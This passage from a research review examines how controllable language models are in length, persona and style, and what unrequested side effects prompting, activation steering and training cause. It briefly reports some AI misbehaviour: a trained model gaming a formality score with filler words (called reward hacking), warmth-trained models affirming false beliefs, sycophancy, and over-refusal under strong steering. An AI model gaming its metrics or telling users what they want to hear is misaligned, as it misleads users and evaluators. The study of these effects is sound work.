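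No study has tested this pattern on one model across length, emotion and persona, and it doesn't explain every case. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports that texts in pilot runs tended to be too short, and that the shortfall grew as the requested reading level got easier. An error that always goes in the same direction is easy to correct. The paper's system multiplies the user's word count by a factor for each reading level before putting it in the prompt. With a factor of 1.25, for example, a request for 400 words becomes a prompt for 500. The system also records the direction of errors in reading difficulty, with a positive number meaning that the text is too hard.

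Even when an error has a sign, positive or negative, whether it counts as "overshoot" depends on where the measurement starts. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* told models to write like people of various ages, and when they imitated a six-year-old, their text was more than three school grades too hard. The paper calls this overshooting because the text was above the target grade. But the models write adult prose by default, so measured from there, they changed too little.

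Models tend to overshoot short length targets and mild personas, but undershoot when asked for strong emotion or childlike prose.

### Letting the user set the strength

If words control degree poorly, a numerical setting outside the prompt may do better. *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, from January 2026, builds one out of two predictions by the same model. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every candidate. The method computes these scores once with the user's system prompt ($z^{\text{sys}}$) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" ($z^{\text{def}}$). It then adds a multiple of the difference:

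$$z = z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}})$$

A function called softmax turns the result into probabilities. At $\alpha = 0$, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose a model is playing a six-year-old who is asked at what temperature iron melts, and its first token can only be "Really" or "1,538". "Really" scores 2 under the child prompt and 0 under the default prompt, while "1,538" scores 3 and 4. With ordinary prompting, "Really" has a 27% chance. The method boosts tokens that the child prompt makes more likely than the default prompt does. At $\alpha = 1$ the scores become 4 and 2, which raises the chance of "Really" to 88%, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is 99%.

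Qwen 2.5 14B's average error in reading grade fell from 3.36 grades to 2.09 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.78 at $\alpha = 2$. More strength doesn't always reduce the error, since the 32B model's fell from 2.74 to 2.39 and then rose to 2.46.

High settings of $\alpha$ also damage other behaviour. When playing a student who is bad at mathematics, the 14B model solved 91.0% of problems with ordinary prompting but only 11.0% at $\alpha = 2$. Its accuracy when playing a good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. The benchmark treats lower accuracy for the weak student as better and sets no target, so a caricature who gets every problem wrong would score best.

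In another test, a model had to answer questions in its assigned field and refuse all others. At $\alpha = 2$, Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.7% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 17.9%, but accepted only 43.9% of questions in its field, down from 98.9%. The paper describes acceptance as stable or rising, but acceptance fell for all five models in its main results. The researchers also tried a more specific contrast, replacing the default prompt with one for an assistant that answers everything. Llama then accepted 97.1% of questions in its field but refused only 55.3% of the off-topic ones.

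The method roughly doubles the computation, because every token needs two predictions. *DIAL* avoids most of that cost by training a small add-on, called an adapter, to imitate the combined prediction. The prediction it imitates is

$$\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the next-token probabilities without the instruction and $\pi_{\text{prompted}}$ gives them with it. Taking logarithms turns this into the same kind of sum as before, with a different zero point. Level 1 is now ordinary prompting, and level 2 corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. Levels below 1 make the instruction weaker than a prompt would, which is what someone who wants only a touch of humour needs.

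The adapter is trained on each instruction at 24 random levels between 0.5 and 2. The adapted model writes an answer, and training reduces the gap between its probabilities and $\pi_\lambda$ at every token. Training needs no example answers or human ratings.

When the model is in use, the adapter works on the numbers that represent the text inside one layer of the model. From the instruction and the most recent tokens, it computes a direction $u$ and a threshold $\tau$ that depends on the level. If the internal state $h$ hasn't gone far enough in that direction, the adapter pushes it to the threshold:

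$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - u \cdot h)\,u$$

The adapter pushes the model's state only as far as the threshold, so it intervenes less when the model is already doing what the user wants. If the threshold is 5, the adapter pushes a state at 3 up by 2 and leaves a state at 6 alone. A further step adjusts the overall size of the state. The adapted model runs at 96% to 99% of its normal speed in a standard serving program.

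The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on personas left out of training. Three judge models scored persona strength and coherence from 0 to 100.

| Setting | Humorous | Apathetic | Average of seven personas | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.7 | 0.7 | 12.1 | 98.3 |
| Adapter, level 0.5 | 78.3 | 3.1 | 30.6 | 96.3 |
| Adapter, level 1 | 95.8 | 24.9 | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| Adapter, level 1.5 | 97.6 | 62.6 | 87.9 | 79.0 |
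| Adapter, level 2 | 98.2 | 75.7 | 90.9 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary prompt | 95.2 | 87.0 | 92.6 | 84.2 |

The average rises steadily with the level, which no prompt wording achieved, but coherence falls from 96.3 to 73.9. At full strength, an ordinary prompt gives a better average and better coherence, so the adapter is mainly useful for intermediate levels.

Personas differ widely despite the steady average. At level 0.5, the model is already very humorous but hardly apathetic. The effect of a given level also varies by model. Level 2 gives an average of 90.9 on Gemma but only 53.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. A user can raise or lower the level but can't know in advance what a given level will produce.

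The paper also doesn't show whether intermediate levels give intermediate lengths. It opens with a user who types "Keep it short" and gets an answer that is far too short, but it tests length only through IFEval's checks, which are pass-or-fail.

*DIAL* suggests showing the user several versions at different levels, which would avoid the need to define "slightly". *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives users sliders for attributes such as enthusiasm and playfulness. It tests them by fitting a straight line to the judge scores at intensity levels from 1 to 7, so the slope shows the average change in score per level. But a slope can miss sudden jumps, like the one in the humorous persona between no steering and level 0.5.

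*Persona Dosing* (2026) measures how strongly a model expresses a trait at different steering strengths, then uses those measurements to choose the strength for a requested score. On new questions, this produced intermediate levels of the trained traits, within the range steering could reach. Each new trait needs its own measurements. The method also targets the average over many answers, so a single reply may still express the trait too strongly or too weakly.

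## Side effects: changes nobody asked for

A model can change one attribute by the right amount and still alter others the user never mentioned. In the rewriting test by Chang and colleagues, larger and newer models had lower miscalibration, but orthogonality, the score for side effects, hardly changed.

### The 2025 rewriting results

These results are now a historical baseline. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality in Meta's Llama 3 family, at 0.718, which means its typical rewrite changed the text slightly more in unrequested ways than in the requested one. Random movement would score about 0.91. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern. Some differences between models were statistically significant but small.

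The score of 0.718 doesn't show how much of the sideways movement was unrequested, because making the requested changes in the wrong proportions also raises it.

Chang and colleagues give more direct evidence in a diagram of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to requests that named reading difficulty but not formality. Difficulty increases from left to right and formality from bottom to top, with an arrow from each source text to its rewrite. The arrows generally run from the lower left to the upper right, whereas they would all be horizontal if the model had changed only difficulty. When the model made an easy, informal text harder, it also made it more formal.

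All the requests in the diagram must also have asked for changes in length and variety of vocabulary, since each request named three attributes. The program chose the directions of those changes at random, so they probably don't explain a steady drift towards formality, though a test that changed only difficulty would be cleaner. Part of the flow is interpolated between the observed rewrites, so the diagram is a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its size.

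### Does the model add the link?

Difficult texts tend to be formal, so a model might have learned the link from ordinary writing. Chang and colleagues tried to separate the correlations in their source texts from any that the model adds. They took all the rewrites from an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B answered each request 128 times, and fitted a regression for each attribute in turn:

$$\text{output} = \beta\,\text{source} + \sum_j \gamma_j\,\text{request}_j + u_{\text{text}} + \varepsilon$$

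Here $\text{request}_j$ is the requested change in attribute $j$, $u_{\text{text}}$ is an adjustment for each source text, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is the actual score minus the predicted score. Suppose the regression predicts a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.5 for a rewrite that scores 0.7 and 0.6. Both residuals are then +0.1. If the two residuals rise and fall together across many rewrites, something other than the source and the request links the attributes.

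Several pairs of attributes were positively correlated in the source texts, but many of those correlations were negative in the residuals. The researchers take this as a sign that the model itself links attributes in ways that the source texts and instructions don't explain.

This evidence is weak. The study is small-scale by its own description and covers only one small model. No human editors rewrote the same texts for comparison, so the residual correlations could come from the scoring formulas instead of the model's habits.

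The method also doesn't quite fit the question. If asking for a harder text makes a model write more formally, the regression attributes the extra formality to the request, through the coefficient $\gamma$ for difficulty, and leaves it out of the residual. The residuals describe how rewrites scatter around their predicted scores, but the current in the diagram is a shift in the predicted scores, which the coefficients would measure directly. If difficulty and formality were among the pairs whose correlation reversed, the scatter would even run in the opposite direction to the current.

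### What one style word changes

Developers often ask a model for a general style, such as "be friendly", instead of an attribute that a program can count. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured what else such an instruction changes.

The researchers surveyed the prompts in 125 papers on conversational agents to find commonly used style words. Sixteen words appeared in at least five papers. The researchers dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" because they planned to hold length constant. That left six practical styles (efficient, impartial, expert, helpful, professional and informative) and seven sociable ones (outgoing, friendly, curious, polite, engaging, empathetic and caring).

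Eight models, most of them small, replied to opening messages from two kinds of dialogue: tasks, such as writing a Python function, and everyday remarks, such as asking whether a seat is taken. Each model answered both without a style instruction and with each of the 13 words as the instruction.

A longer answer may seem more helpful or informative whatever its style, so the researchers matched lengths. They had each model answer each message five times without a length limit, took the average word count, and asked for about that many words in every later answer. The same judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared each styled answer with a neutral one and had to choose which was, for example, more professional. A win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference to that quality.

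Each instruction leaves 12 styles unrequested, which gives 156 pairs of a requested and an unrequested style for each model and kind of dialogue. The win rate for an unrequested style differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, in either direction. The average for a single model and kind of dialogue ranged from 7.8 to 22.3 points. With 500 comparisons per pair, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 2 to 4 points, so it doesn't explain most of the shift.

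A win rate measures how often the judge picked an answer, not how much the answer changed. If every friendly answer were only slightly less professional than its neutral counterpart, the win rate could still be 0%. The average also includes changes that few users would mind, such as a friendly answer seeming more polite.

Asking for one practical style tended to raise the others, and the same was true of the sociable styles. Most conflicts were between the two groups. In six of the eight models, the top-ranked conflict in everyday dialogue was that friendly prompts made answers less professional. Llama 3.1 8B also showed this conflict, with friendly answers winning only 37.6% of comparisons on professionalism. In the most extreme case, Qwen 3.5 27B, they won 9%.

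Side effects also depended on direction, so a developer who knows that prompting for one style increases another can't assume the reverse. In everyday dialogue, prompts for helpful answers made the answers more outgoing, but prompts for outgoing answers made them less helpful. In task dialogue, prompts for expert answers made them seem more curious, while prompts for curious answers made them seem less expert.

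Cho and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording of one model's answers, Gemma 4 E4B's. Its friendly answers added words such as "wonderful", reassurance and follow-up questions. Among pairs in which the judge found the neutral answer more professional, 66.9% had an exclamation mark only in the friendly answer, compared with 29.2% of the other pairs. Expert answers added alternatives, caveats and edge cases, and seemed less efficient, especially on open-ended topics. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a model expresses a style through a set of features, some of which affect other qualities.

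No humans checked the judge's verdicts. GPT-5.5 rejudged the answers of five of the models and agreed with the original judge on 76% of individual comparisons. The two judges' win rates were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.979, so the averages are much more reliable than any single verdict. Both judges are language models, however, so their verdicts on professionalism could still differ from people's in the same way.

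### Getting the lost style back

For each model and kind of dialogue, Cho and colleagues picked one side effect and tried to reverse it in four ways.

The simplest method was to name both styles in the prompt, as in "Please be friendly but professional". When the problem was an unwanted increase in a style, the prompt used "but not" instead. Activation steering kept the one-style prompt but pushed the model's internal state towards the missing style. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to respond to the one-style prompt with the answers it had given to the two-style prompt. Direct preference optimisation treated those answers as preferred and the original answers to the one-style prompt as rejected.

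The table shows the average change in win rate in percentage points. For the unrequested style, a positive number means a change in the intended direction.

| Method | Requested style | Unrequested style | Cases where the unrequested style ended on the intended side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 | +28.5 | 87.5% |
| Activation steering | −21.9 | +19.2 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −22.1 | +26.6 | 83.3% |
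| Direct preference optimisation | −26.9 | +29.8 | 50.0% |

Prompting restored the lost style while weakening the requested one the least, and preference training weakened it the most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompting figures cover all eight models and the others cover only the six whose weights are public. On those six, the full results imply that prompting restored the lost style by about 32 points and weakened the requested one by about 17. It was still the best method on both measures, but its advantage in preserving the requested style was smaller than the table suggests.

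Preference training sometimes overcorrected badly. In everyday dialogue, it raised Qwen 3.5 9B's win rate for professionalism from 15% to 89% but cut its win rate for friendliness from 94% to 43%, so a model told to be friendly came across as less friendly than one with no instruction. In one example, a student says the teacher should allow more time for an assignment. The original friendly answer agrees enthusiastically. After preference training, the answer begins "While the current deadline is firm", so the training changed the answer's position as well as its tone.

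The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. When the prompt asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to be both friendly and professional, its win rate rose from 70% to 83% for friendliness and from 36% to 81% for professionalism.

### When is an unrequested change an error?

Studies by Chang and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues show that models change things the prompt didn't mention, but neither group asked users which changes they wanted. Whether a change is a mistake depends on where it comes from and who is affected by it.

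Some side effects arise partly from how the scores are calculated. In one of the rewriting examples, Llama 3.1 8B had to make an informal story more formal and easier to read. It changed "i know x" to "The individual in question, who shall be referred to as X". Pronouns fell from 20.9% to 8.7% of the words and nouns rose from 8.8% to 22.0%, which raised the formality score as requested. But the average word grew from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which added 7.1 school grades to the reading difficulty. To offset that through sentence length alone, the model would have had to cut its average sentence from 22 words to about four.

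The formulas make this request hard, but the model could have done better by choosing shorter nouns as well as shorter sentences. Most readers would also agree that the new version is harder to read. So a link between two formulas is a reason to check a side effect, but not enough to dismiss it. Researchers can score the same rewrites with measures that don't share components, and can also see whether a skilled editor can avoid the effect. The judge's categories in the style study also overlap, since a caring answer will nearly always seem empathetic.

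A user would expect some other changes from the style word itself. Someone who asks for a friendly reply probably expects it to be polite, and someone who asks for an expert opinion may expect caveats. Cho and colleagues tried to exclude expected changes by counting a shift as a side effect only if it went against the similarity of the two style words, as measured by an embedding model, which turns words into vectors. "Friendly" and "professional" are more similar than the average pair on their list, so friendly answers should be more professional under this rule. They were less professional, so the researchers counted the shift as a side effect.

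Similarity of this kind is a poor guide to what people expect. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" can also count as similar, because people use them in the same contexts. Many people would expect a friendly reply to be less businesslike. Across all the pairs, similarity explained only 12.9% of the variation in win rates. The researchers say that their score doesn't establish whether a shift conflicts with users' expectations. The rule also picked out impartial answers that seemed more professional, which few users would complain about. To remove that effect, the researchers told Gemma 4 31B to be impartial but not professional, and its win rate for impartiality fell from 75% to 39%.

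The standard prompt in the rewriting test banned changes other than the one requested, so extra formality is harder to defend as a side effect the user should have expected. But a user who types only "make this harder to read" might want a more formal text.

Almost any user would reject other side effects, such as a loss of accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

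When the warmth comes from a prompt, its effect on accuracy varies by model and task. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that a prompt for warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics from 91.5% to 84.6% but raised a Llama model's from 39.0% to 64.6%. This gain may have come from the detailed prompt also helping the model reason. The same prompt halved the Llama model's score on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Developers therefore have to check accuracy on the tasks their product will handle.

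Stronger models also have such conflicts. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy. The prompt reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in all eight, but seven of them also failed more often to validate users when it was appropriate.

Researchers could fairly easily ask users about the disputed cases. They could show people a request and two answers that fulfil it equally well, one with the unrequested change and one without, and ask which they prefer. If most people preferred the answer with the change, it would make little sense to count the change as an error.

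### Side effects of training for style

Training changes a model for everyone who uses it, not just for one conversation as a prompt does. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on only 519 example answers to make it write shorter, plainer Korean. The share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3% to 0.6%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then measured two behaviours that the training wasn't supposed to affect.

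One side effect was a change in how often the model answered socially loaded questions when the text it was given didn't contain the answer. The correct response was "unknown", but the original model picked an answer 18.6% of the time. Three runs of style training raised that rate by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. But when Han trained on the same prompts with the original long answers, the rate fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points. The two kinds of training therefore differed by 2.3 points on average (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6), so comparing the style-trained models only with the original would have understated the effect of the style. Further controls for length and hedging didn't settle which feature of the examples was responsible.

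The other behaviour was including warnings in investment guidance, for example that investors could lose their principal. A strict checker found 27.6% of the required warnings in the original model's answers and 6.1% after style training. Han then told both models how long their answers should be. At 100 or 200 characters, there was no detectable difference between them, and at 400 or 800 characters, the style-trained model was only 3 to 5 points behind. Shorter answers are therefore enough to produce most of the drop. These figures are less reliable than the others, because Han couldn't confirm afterwards which model each run had used.

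The missing warnings don't fit neatly into either of the last two kinds of change. Anyone who asks for short answers should expect to lose some content, but an investor would still want the warning about losing money. The omission was also avoidable, since further training on examples with warnings raised the warning rate to 94.5% while the median answer grew to only 204 characters.

Effects of this kind can't appear in the style study by Cho and colleagues because they held length constant, which helped them isolate tone. In ordinary use, however, a style instruction may change an answer's length and, with it, the content.

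Training can also spread a habit beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The reward for that personality scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI retired the personality after launching GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had it, but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause.

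### Finding effects that nobody thought to measure

A test with a fixed list of attributes would probably not have included goblins. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to propose what to measure.

The method compares a model before and after a change. Both versions answer the same prompts, grouped by subject. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and describes a difference between the versions. Another model receives that description and a new answer, without a label showing which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each version. A difference counts as validated if these scores separate the versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

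Pope and colleagues tested whether the method finds real changes by prompting a model to adopt 36 known personas, one at a time. In every run, at least one validated description identified the persona from prompts about other subjects. On average, 65% of the subject groups produced such a description.

They then edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, one of which involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model often strayed to the subject of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. A conventional yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts passed validation, which suggests that the method doesn't readily invent differences. On prompts that ask the model to complete factual statements, its answers had become slightly vaguer and less accurate,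 and about 10 of 50 descriptions passed.

The method finds only differences that its prompts bring out, and it may miss rare failures. It also reports intended and unintended changes together, so a person has to sort them. None of the three real cases involved training for style, so it is unclear whether the method would have caught the goblins early.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that asking a language model to compare two models' outputs was about as accurate as a more elaborate method, which makes audits for side effects practical for outside testers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for differences in the models' internals instead, and treats each one as needing further validation. Both approaches can miss differences, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a change had no side effects.

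## How far prompting, resampling and training help

Rewording the prompt takes the least compute of the ways to deal with a side effect. A user can also ask for several answers and keep the best, which multiplies the compute needed for each request. Retraining the model takes more compute up front. Chang and colleagues tried all three on Llama 3.1 8B, and other groups have tested activation steering.

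### Rewording the request

Chang and colleagues started by directly asking the model to change named attributes, with or without telling it to change nothing else. In one variant, they asked the model to propose a few concrete edits before rewriting, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model sets out its reasoning first. In others, they gave it specific advice, such as using fewer contractions, or expressed the request on a scale from 1 to 10. As a worst case, they asked only for something vague, such as a "higher-quality" text.

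More detailed prompts tended to reduce miscalibration, but orthogonality stayed high with every prompt. When the direct request included an instruction to change nothing else, orthogonality fell somewhat but miscalibration rose.

The advice itself was flawed. A program had collected it from the edits that Llama 3.1 8B proposed in its chain-of-thought answers. In the published sample prompt, the user wants a longer, more formal text with less varied vocabulary and the same reading difficulty. Yet the advice includes combining short sentences into longer ones, which would raise the reading grade as a side effect. It also recommends replacing vague words with more specific ones, which could easily make the vocabulary more varied. This is only one prompt, but it suggests why planning first didn't help much, since the plan can also link formality with long sentences.

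None of the published prompts named the attribute that should stay fixed. "Keep the reading level the same" is easier to act on than "change nothing else", and in the style study by Cho and colleagues, naming both styles recovered much of the style that would otherwise have weakened. The prompt comparison also tested only one small model, from 2024, and the rewordings did little to reduce its side effects. It doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain from a better prompt.

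### Asking again and keeping the best answer

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores best. Chang and colleagues kept the answer with the lowest steering error and tried N from 4 to 128 on the main test with four attributes.

With four attempts per request, Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single answer from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Llama 3.1 8B's median orthogonality fell to 0.673, below the 0.718 that Llama 3.3 70B achieved with one answer. These results show that the small model can write better answers than the one it usually gives. They don't show that it is more steerable than GPT-4.1, which would presumably also have improved with four attempts.

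Sampling more answers reduced the error slowly. Each doubling of N, the number of answers sampled, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. After five doublings, from N = 4 to N = 128, the median error was still at least 0.249.

A little probability shows how rare the better answers are. Suppose someone ranks all the answers a model might give to a request from best to worst. The chance that none of N random answers falls in the top share $q$ is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to one half gives the typical rank of the best answer:

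$$q = 1 - 0.5^{1/N}$$

For four attempts, $q$ is about 16%, and for 128 it is about 0.5%. The model would therefore match or beat the typical best of 128 only about once in 190 tries. If one answer in 100 is good enough for the user, four attempts will include such an answer 4% of the time, and 128 attempts will do so 72% of the time.

In Vafa and colleagues' terms, these better answers are producible but hard to reach. The small model therefore fails partly because it tends to produce other answers, and a larger model isn't the only possible remedy.

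In practice, someone has to recognise the best answer. The program in this experiment had the exact target on every axis, but a user who types "slightly more formal" hasn't specified one. A product could guess the target and measure each candidate against it, or it could show the candidates to the user. Users may tolerate reading four versions of an email, but they are unlikely to read 128. Chang and colleagues found that some users in public chat logs already ask for another attempt when they dislike the first.

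Using the same formulas to choose an answer and to grade it also makes the result look better than it is. Some of the selected answers will be better texts, but others will just have sentence lengths and word classes that happen to score well. All 2,048 answers selected at N = 128 passed the check that they were still about the same subject, so the program wasn't selecting nonsense, but the check is too loose to show anything more.

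### Training on the steering error

If good answers exist but are rare, training might make them common. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using a program to score its answers. The 3,072 training requests paired each of 384 texts with eight goals, and each request asked for a change in either reading difficulty or formality, but not both.

For each request, the model writes 64 versions. The reward for a version is its steering error with a minus sign in front, so a version closer to the goal earns more. Some requests are harder than others, and an error of 0.3 may be good for one and poor for another. The method therefore compares each version with the average of the other versions written for the same request:

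$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for version $i$ and $n$ is the number of versions. This is a leave-one-out comparison because the average excludes the version being compared. Suppose there are four versions, with errors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. The best has a reward of −0.1 and the other three average −0.37, so its advantage $A_i$ is +0.27. The worst has an advantage of −0.27, and the two in the middle have 0. Training then raises the probability of the best version and lowers that of the worst.

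The researchers train on only the eight best and eight worst of the 64 versions. They add a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a term that makes the change in probability reflect the difference in reward, so that a version far better than another gains more than one that is barely better. They also give unusual source texts more weight, using the same classifier method that selects texts for the probe, because the most common kinds of text would otherwise dominate the training.

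The test used 1,024 requests about 64 texts that were not in the training set. The last two rows of the table show models trained on only one part of the error.

| Model | Mean steering error | Mean miscalibration | Mean orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
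| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

These numbers are means from a test with two attributes, so they aren't comparable with the medians from the main test with four. An advantage of the simpler test is that orthogonality does measure side effects, because when the user asks for a change in one attribute, the only sideways direction is the attribute they didn't mention.

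Training on the full error cut the mean error by 60%. A single answer from the trained model was much closer to the goal than the best of 128 answers from the untrained one. Most of the gain came from changing the text by a better amount.

Orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's running text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table has that figure for best-of-128.)

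Rewarding low orthogonality directly doesn't fix this. The model trained that way reached an orthogonality of 0.025, but its steering error was worse than before training, because orthogonality doesn't measure how far a text moves. Training on miscalibration alone did nothing to discourage the model from changing the other attribute.

### Reading the side-effect scores

The untrained model's orthogonality looks better than it should because the model copied 13.2% of the texts unchanged. If every copy scored 0, the model averaged about 0.169 on the texts it did rewrite. The trained model never copied a text, so its score of 0.160 is about the same as that average, or slightly better.

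The trained model also edited more heavily. Since the unrequested share of the change stayed the same, this would suggest that unrequested changes grew in absolute terms. However, Chang and colleagues see less unrequested movement after training in their diagrams of individual rewrites, although plenty remains when a request concerns formality. Reporting the raw change in the unrequested attribute would resolve the disagreement, which averages of a ratio can't do.

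The researchers also gave the model correlated and anti-correlated requests. Both kinds require it to change two attributes at once, which it never had to do in training.

| Request | Untrained | Untrained, best of 128 | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Anti-correlated | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |
| Gap | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.005 |

Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the trained model controls the two attributes more independently. That may be right, but the score on anti-correlated requests improved by only 0.013, and the rest of the narrowing comes from worse scores on correlated requests.

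One explanation is that training on single changes weakened the model's tendency to change difficulty and formality together, which had helped on correlated requests, but didn't teach it to make two changes in the right proportion. Since the user asked for both attributes to change, orthogonality here measures errors in that proportion rather than unrequested changes.

### What the trained model writes

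The trained model wrote the gossip version of the talent-show story, while the untrained model copied the article. The trained model's rewrite lowered the formality score from 56.7 to 39.4, almost exactly the target.

The model lowered the formality score by adding filler words such as "totally" and "like". Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the text and interjections from 0.1% to 7.4%, and the formula penalises both. A journalist who wanted a more relaxed article would probably choose plainer words and a more personal tone instead. The steering error fell from 0.564 to 0.267, and nearly all of the remaining error came from the rise in reading difficulty.

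This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without serving the score's purpose. The hack is only partial, because the text is certainly informal. The example is also extreme, because the researchers chose the text that the trained model changed the most from among those that the untrained model copied.

Training worked better on the informal story in which the untrained model had turned "i know x" into "The individual in question". The user wanted an easier text, but the untrained model raised the reading grade from 6.0 to 13.2. The trained model also used longer words than the original, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which brought the grade to 5.8. It wrote sentences such as "The events of last night occurred after midnight." It also kept the narrator's romantic interest in a friend, which the untrained model had dropped. An editor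 might well have taken the same approach, though the researchers picked this example because it showed the largest reduction in unrequested change.

Two hand-picked texts can't show which kind of rewrite is typical. No person or independent judge rated the trained model's output, so nobody knows how much of the 60% reduction in error a reader would notice. The test requests used the same template as the training requests, so a user who phrases requests differently may see less benefit. Chang and colleagues haven't tried the method on larger models or on more than two attributes.

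Training takes a reasonable amount of compute if its results hold up. The main training run took six GPU-days. Best-of-128 took up to eight GPU-hours for 2,048 requests, while generating one answer per request took about half a GPU-hour. At those rates, training uses less total compute than best-of-128 after about 40,000 requests.

### Steering from inside the model

The simplest form of activation steering adds the same list of numbers, the steering vector $v$, to the model's internal state (its activations) at every token:

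$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ is the new one and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A developer can find $v$ for enthusiasm by averaging the activations from enthusiastic answers and subtracting the average for unenthusiastic ones, a method called DiffMean. More elaborate methods learn the vector through training. The main model stays unchanged, and the developer can turn the effect up or down more directly than any prompt allows. Steering this way requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a closed model through a chat window can't do it.

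*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well activation steering works as requests become more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts from personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the model should express a general quality, such as enthusiasm. The middle level specifies how to express it, such as with celebratory emphasis. The narrowest level requires an exact expression, such as the word "hooray" for enthusiasm or "(i.e.," for a more redundant style.

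The researchers tested each concept with 30 questions on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini gave every answer three scores from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the question and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one is low. The table gives averages over the three subject areas for Gemma 2 9B, calculated from the full results. RePS learns its vector from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

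| Method | General idea | Manner | Exact expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The paper's summary gives somewhat lower averages for the activation methods, such as a fall from 2.94 to 1.72 for RePS, but the pattern is the same. Activation steering matches prompting on general requests and falls behind as requests become more specific. DiffMean hardly ever produces the exact expression.

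This is understandable, because a vector averaged over many answers captures what they have in common, which is more likely to be a mood than a particular word, whereas a prompt can name the word. Increasing the vector's strength made the concepts more prominent only up to a point, after which the answers became less fluent and less relevant. At the narrowest level, the text often got worse without the required expression appearing. Xu and colleagues didn't claim to have found the best setting for every concept, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

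### Can activation steering imitate a prompt?

A constant vector pushes equally hard on every token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found that it has a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)$$

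The method trains $v$, $w$ and $b$ to bring the activations close to those the prompt would have produced. It trains only on examples in which the prompt worked, so it can in principle outperform the prompt. A-PSR is the version that acts on every layer.

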